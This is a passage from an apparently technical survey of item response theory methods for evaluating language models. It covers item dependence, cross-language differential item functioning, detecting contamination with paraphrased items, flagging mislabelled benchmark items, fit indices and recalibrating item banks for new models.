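The two findings are compatible, because weak dependence matters when it affects many pairs. If n equally weighted items have an average leftover correlation of r, the variance of the ability estimate is larger than stated by a factor of

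1 + (n − 1)r

With 100 items and an r of only 0.01, the variance nearly doubles and the true standard error is 1.4 times the stated one. Li and colleagues report average Q3 values between 0.002 and 0.011 before adjustment. Estimating the abilities from the same answers slightly distorts these values, so they don't translate directly into extra error, but they are too large to ignore. In an adaptive test, the extra error could be larger than the average suggests if the selection rule keeps choosing items of one kind.

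Some dependence between items comes from how the tester asks the questions. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, sent each question to the model separately so that no answer could influence the next. This removes one source of dependence, but all the items still share a prompt format and a scoring rule. If a model can't follow the format, its failures will be correlated across items that it could otherwise have solved.

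Format can greatly affect small models' answers. Luo and colleagues asked 18 models 2,399 multiple-choice questions, then changed the letters attached to the options while keeping their wording and order. When choosing by letter, the models kept the same option only 57 per cent of the time. An item's difficulty and discrimination therefore depend on its prompt and scoring rule, and a tester who changes either should not assume that the old values still apply.

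Another mistake is to count repeated attempts at the same item as separate observations. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) treats all of a model's attempts at one item as a single outcome, because counting them separately would inflate the sample. The same problem arises when estimating ability. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from GPT-4o mini twice, about 9 per cent of the answers differed, which implies that chance on a single attempt contributes a variance of only about 0.04. If the total variance of an answer, P(1 − P), averages 0.2, most of the uncertainty is about whether this model can solve this item, and repetition doesn't reduce that. By this estimate, ten attempts at one item are worth about 1.2 attempts at different items. Repeated runs are useful for measuring a model's consistency, but new items are a better use of money for estimating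 its ability.

### Does an item behave the same way for every group?

An item has differential item functioning (DIF) if subjects of the same ability but from different groups have different chances of getting it right. A check for DIF has to compare subjects of equal ability, because a group that does worse on an item may just be weaker overall. The Mantel-Haenszel method sorts subjects into ability bands and compares the groups within each band. Another method predicts each answer from ability and group, and checks whether group still matters once ability is accounted for. Both need some trustworthy items, called anchors, to put the groups on one scale. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) uses families of models as the groups.

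Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, instead compared translations of the same items. They tested about 100 models on 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages and 400 MMLU questions in seven, and fitted item response models to each language separately. In the 3PL fits, the average rank correlation between two languages was about 0.5 for difficulty and about 0.35 for guessing, but only 0.10 for discrimination.

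Noise must explain part of the difference in discrimination between languages, because 100 models give a poor estimate of it even in one language. But Dhar and colleagues fitted separate halves of the models in the same language and found strong agreement, so noise can't explain all of it. A bank calibrated in English may keep roughly the right order of difficulty in another language but lose most of its information about which items discriminate best. An adaptive test needs that information to save more than a Rasch test would.

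Even after allowing for some languages being harder overall, 48 per cent of the mathematics problems and 32 per cent of the MMLU questions differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. The average shift in difficulty was 1.14 on the mathematics problems and 1.50 on MMLU. Swahili was the most affected language on MMLU, with significant differences in 69 per cent of items.

These shifts affect ability estimates less than the figures above suggest, provided they go in both directions and so partly cancel out. Suppose they follow a bell curve with an average size of 1.14. In a test of 50 matched Rasch items, they would raise the error in the ability estimate from about 0.28 to 0.35, and a tester would need about 50 per cent more items to restore the original precision. Shifts that all go the same way, as they might if a whole topic translates badly, don't cancel out.

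### What contamination does to the estimates

Contamination is a form of DIF. A question that leaked into some models' training data is easier for those models than for others of the same ability. Standard DIF tests are hard to apply here because nobody knows exactly which models saw which items. Grouping models by whether their training ended before the benchmark came out would confound contamination with ability, because the later models are also the better ones. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) examined 12 models and 11 benchmarks and found that nine of the benchmarks had no clean models.

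Xiao and Cheng therefore compared each model's score on the original questions with its score on paraphrases. A model that understands a question should do about as well on a paraphrase, while one that memorised it should do better on the original. But paraphrasing can also make items harder for every model. Even clean models lost about 21 percentage points on HellaSwag, so Xiao and Cheng subtracted the gap of an untouched Llama-2 model from each model's gap.

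They tried the method on copies of Llama-2 that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Training on the test questions widened the gap by 19 points on average, and training on the legitimate practice set did not widen it. The method did not detect models trained on the paraphrases, which scored higher on the paraphrases than on the originals. A second comparison, with newly written questions, detected these models.

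Among 47 public models, contamination hardly changed the ranking. The models' rankings by Rasch ability on the original and paraphrased items had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. With newly written questions, the correlation was 0.972. The results are reassuring for leaderboards, but they come from models of the Llama-3 generation and earlier, and they don't rule out large effects on individual models. The contamination estimate for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K was 16 points, and one of the deliberately contaminated models dropped 17 places on the paraphrased items.

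Memorised items distort ability estimates more on an adaptive test than on a fixed one. Suppose a model has memorised a tenth of the items and always gets them right. On a fixed set of equally hard items, this might raise its score from 70 to 73 per cent, which adds about 0.15 to its Rasch ability. An adaptive test keeps choosing items that the model should get right only half the time, so memorisation turns more wrong answers into right ones, and the estimate settles about 0.22 too high. If the model has memorised a fifth of the items, the error is 0.31 on the fixed test and 0.51 on the adaptive one. If it has memorised half, the adaptive estimate keeps climbing until the bank runs out of harder items.

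Leaks also distort calibration. If an item has leaked into the training data of only the newer, stronger calibration models, it seems to separate strong models from weak ones very sharply, so the Fisher rule tends to select it.

### Finding bad items

Fitted parameters can be used to find faulty items as well as to rank models. As in the small response matrix at the start, a negative discrimination suggests a wrong answer key. A discrimination near zero is more ambiguous, because the item may be mislabelled, be badly worded, or test something unrelated to the rest of the benchmark.

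Land and Bikel built a sharper test from the four-parameter model, which adds a ceiling d:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

They fitted each item twice, once with d fixed at 1, so that the chance of giving the official answer rises with ability, and once with d fixed at 0, so that it falls. They flagged an item as suspect if the second curve fitted better, which was the case for 874 of 19,164 items. According to their model-compiled labels, 81 per cent of the flagged items were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3 per cent of the rest.

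Among the 200 most suspect items, the full method was right on 95 per cent of them, and ranking items by low 2PL discrimination was right on 73 per cent. A much simpler approach, looking for items on which the ten strongest models disagree with the answer key, was right on 92 per cent, so a tester who doesn't want to fit a four-parameter model can get most of the benefit without it. The full method also doesn't need a huge panel. For the 100 most suspect items, its accuracy was 97 per cent with 57 models and 85 per cent with 15.

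Reading the flagged items revealed two sources of error. Many benchmarks label answers by a mechanical rule, such as marking a response correct because it has the requested format, even if the other response is better. Others copy errors from older benchmarks. A person still has to check each flagged item, because a trick question can produce the same pattern as a wrong answer key. On a trick question, weak models sometimes guess right, while strong models all choose the same plausible wrong answer.

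Known mislabelled items can also help detect contamination, since a model has little reason to agree with a wrong answer unless it has seen it. One reward model (a model that scores other models' responses for use in training) agreed with 78 per cent of the flagged labels on preference benchmarks, while its peers agreed with 38 per cent. Land and Bikel point out that it may instead have been tuned too closely to these benchmarks, and its answers alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

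Hofmann and colleagues counted mislabelled MMLU items, as described earlier, and found that the Fisher rule keeps most of them out of an adaptive test without anyone looking for them. This protection is probably weakest at the top of the scale, where an item with a wrong answer key looks just like a very hard one.

### Does the fitted model match the data?

Psychometricians often summarise the fit of an item response model with the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA). Li and colleagues base it on a statistic called M₂, which compares the share of subjects who pass each item, and each pair of items, with the shares that the fitted model predicts. With N subjects and df degrees of freedom (the number of these shares minus the number of fitted parameters),

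RMSEA = √((M₂ − df) / (df × (N − 1)))

If the model is right, M₂ is close to df and the RMSEA is close to 0. Li and colleagues call values below 0.05 good, values up to 0.08 acceptable and values above 0.10 poor. They calculated it for ATLAS and for two fixed subsets whose developers had not reported it:

| Benchmark | ATLAS | metabench | tinyBenchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 0.057 | 0.052 | 364 |
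| TruthfulQA | 0.069 | 0.139 | 371 |
| HellaSwag | 0.048 | 0.050 | 647 |
| GSM8K | 0.044 | 0.042 | 507 |
| ARC | 0.060 | 0.081 | 370 |

ATLAS and metabench fit about equally well on three of the five benchmarks, and ATLAS fits better on TruthfulQA and ARC. The values for tinyBenchmarks are far larger. For comparison, the single factor that fitted Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' safety benchmarks badly had an RMSEA of 0.32. With the 395 language models used for tinyBenchmarks, an RMSEA of 364 would mean that M₂ was about 52 million times the value expected under a good fit.

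Li and colleagues describe this as severe misfit and attribute it to estimating up to 15 abilities from so few models. That explanation is plausible, but it suggests that the calculation failed rather than that the fit is thousands of times worse than poor. M₂ divides each gap by the variation the fitted model predicts. If a fit with too many parameters predicts that some outcome is almost certain, that variation is close to zero and even a small gap becomes enormous. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) has a related problem, with 29 models and 428 items from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. It reports no such fit indices, on the grounds that they would be invalid. The values for tinyBenchmarks should probably have been left out for the same reason. They are also weak evidence of how well tinyBenchmarks predicts scores.

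A good RMSEA is also weaker evidence than it looks. Li and colleagues calibrated HellaSwag in 50 separate parts and averaged the RMSEA over them. Only about 2 per cent of all item pairs fall within the same part, so the average can't reveal dependence between items in different parts. Hardy and colleagues found that two arrangements of abilities had the same RMSEA of 0.05 but predicted held-back answers with AUCs of 0.95 and 0.73. They also corrected the RMSEA values in an earlier version of their paper because of a transcription error. Predicting answers that weren't used in the fit is a more direct and less fragile check.

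### Can old items measure new models?

The worst problem with new models arises at the top of the scale, among the items that no calibration model solved. In the earlier example, these all got a difficulty of about 3.7. If their true difficulties are spread evenly from 3 to 7, a new model with an ability of 5 will solve about half of them. The software uses a difficulty of 3.7 for all of them, so it will estimate the model's ability at about 3.7. If some of the items have wrong answer keys, the estimate will be even lower.

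Li and colleagues tested less extreme changes on ARC. In one experiment, they left the Mixtral family out of calibration and then tested it. In another, they calibrated on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones. The table shows the average gap between the ability estimates from the short test and those from the whole bank.

| Target standard error | Random split | Mixtral left out | Later releases |
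|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.084 | 0.091 | 0.126 |
| 0.2 | 0.120 | 0.107 | 0.157 |
| 0.3 | 0.117 | 0.109 | 0.162 |

Leaving out the Mixtral family barely changed the ability error, but the error rose by 31 to 50 per cent for later releases. Li and colleagues conclude that calibration transfers reasonably well.

This comparison is too favorable to the adaptive test, however, because the whole-bank ability appears to rest on the same old item parameters. If an item has become easier for new models than its parameters suggest, both ability estimates will be wrong in the same direction, and the gap between them may stay small. The error in predicted accuracy avoids this problem because the full score is a count of correct answers. That error rose from 0.032 to 0.044 in both experiments at the strictest target. Accuracy on 89 random items, the average length of the original test on ARC, should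 be off by at most about 0.042, so the adaptive test seems to have lost its advantage for predicting the benchmark scores of unfamiliar models. Later releases are also not always much stronger, so these results don't contradict the large errors that Zhang and colleagues found for some other methods when every new model was stronger than the old ones.

The remedy is recalibration, which doesn't have to mean running the whole bank again. A tester could proceed as follows:

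1. Choose perhaps 20 new models, most of them strong and from different families.
2. Give them the items that earlier models rarely or never solved, some new and harder items, and about 100 anchors from across the scale.
3. Compare the anchors' difficulties for old and new models, remove any that have shifted, and repeat until the rest agree.
4. Fix the remaining anchors at their old values and estimate the other items on the same scale.

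With 300 hard items and 100 new ones, this takes 10,000 answers, whereas giving all 20 models a bank of 14,000 items would take 280,000. The third step is a DIF test with old and new models as the groups, which can also detect items that have leaked since the last calibration. The new difficulty estimates will be rough, because 20 models give a standard error of about 0.5 even for items of suitable difficulty. That is precise enough to distinguish an item at 4 from one at 6, but not from one at 4.5.

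Testers should recalibrate the item bank when the anchor items' parameters start to shift, or when new models solve a good share of the items that no earlier model solved. They should also record which version of the bank produced each estimate, because a model's estimated ability may change after a refit even if its answers haven't.

### What does the estimate say about capability?

An ability estimate is useful if it predicts something beyond the items that produced it. Li and colleagues found some evidence that it does. Models' ranks on GSM8K and on MMLU's elementary mathematics questions had a correlation of 0.74 when the models were ranked by ability and 0.50 when they were ranked by accuracy. For college and high school chemistry, the figures were 0.90 and 0.44. The chemistry difference is surprisingly large given that only the scoring of the answers changed, so the result is worth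 repeating. But it agrees with Hofmann and colleagues' finding that ability on one benchmark predicts ranks on another better than accuracy does.

The estimate also depends on how much reasoning the model is allowed. Xu and colleagues found that more capable models tended to write longer reasoning before answering on four mathematics benchmarks. If a tester limits the reasoning to save money, the test measures the model's ability under that limit, which may be a poor guide to its ability without one.

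Comparisons with people need even more care. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving human tests to AI systems, points out that comparing two populations requires measurement invariance, meaning that the chance of each answer depends only on the quantity being measured and not on the population. On the medical bank, o1's ability of 2.25 means it answers exam questions much better than the average student. A student at that level would probably also have other skills that the exam assumes, such as noticing that a patient's story doesn't add up, but the fit is not evidence that o1 has them.

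High ability also does not guarantee success on a particular task. A model can be far above average on a benchmark and still fail every question whose answer is "No". Someone who needs to know whether a model can do a specific job, or will refuse a specific kind of dangerous request, should test that directly, with enough items to estimate the success rate. They should use the ability estimate to decide which models to test.
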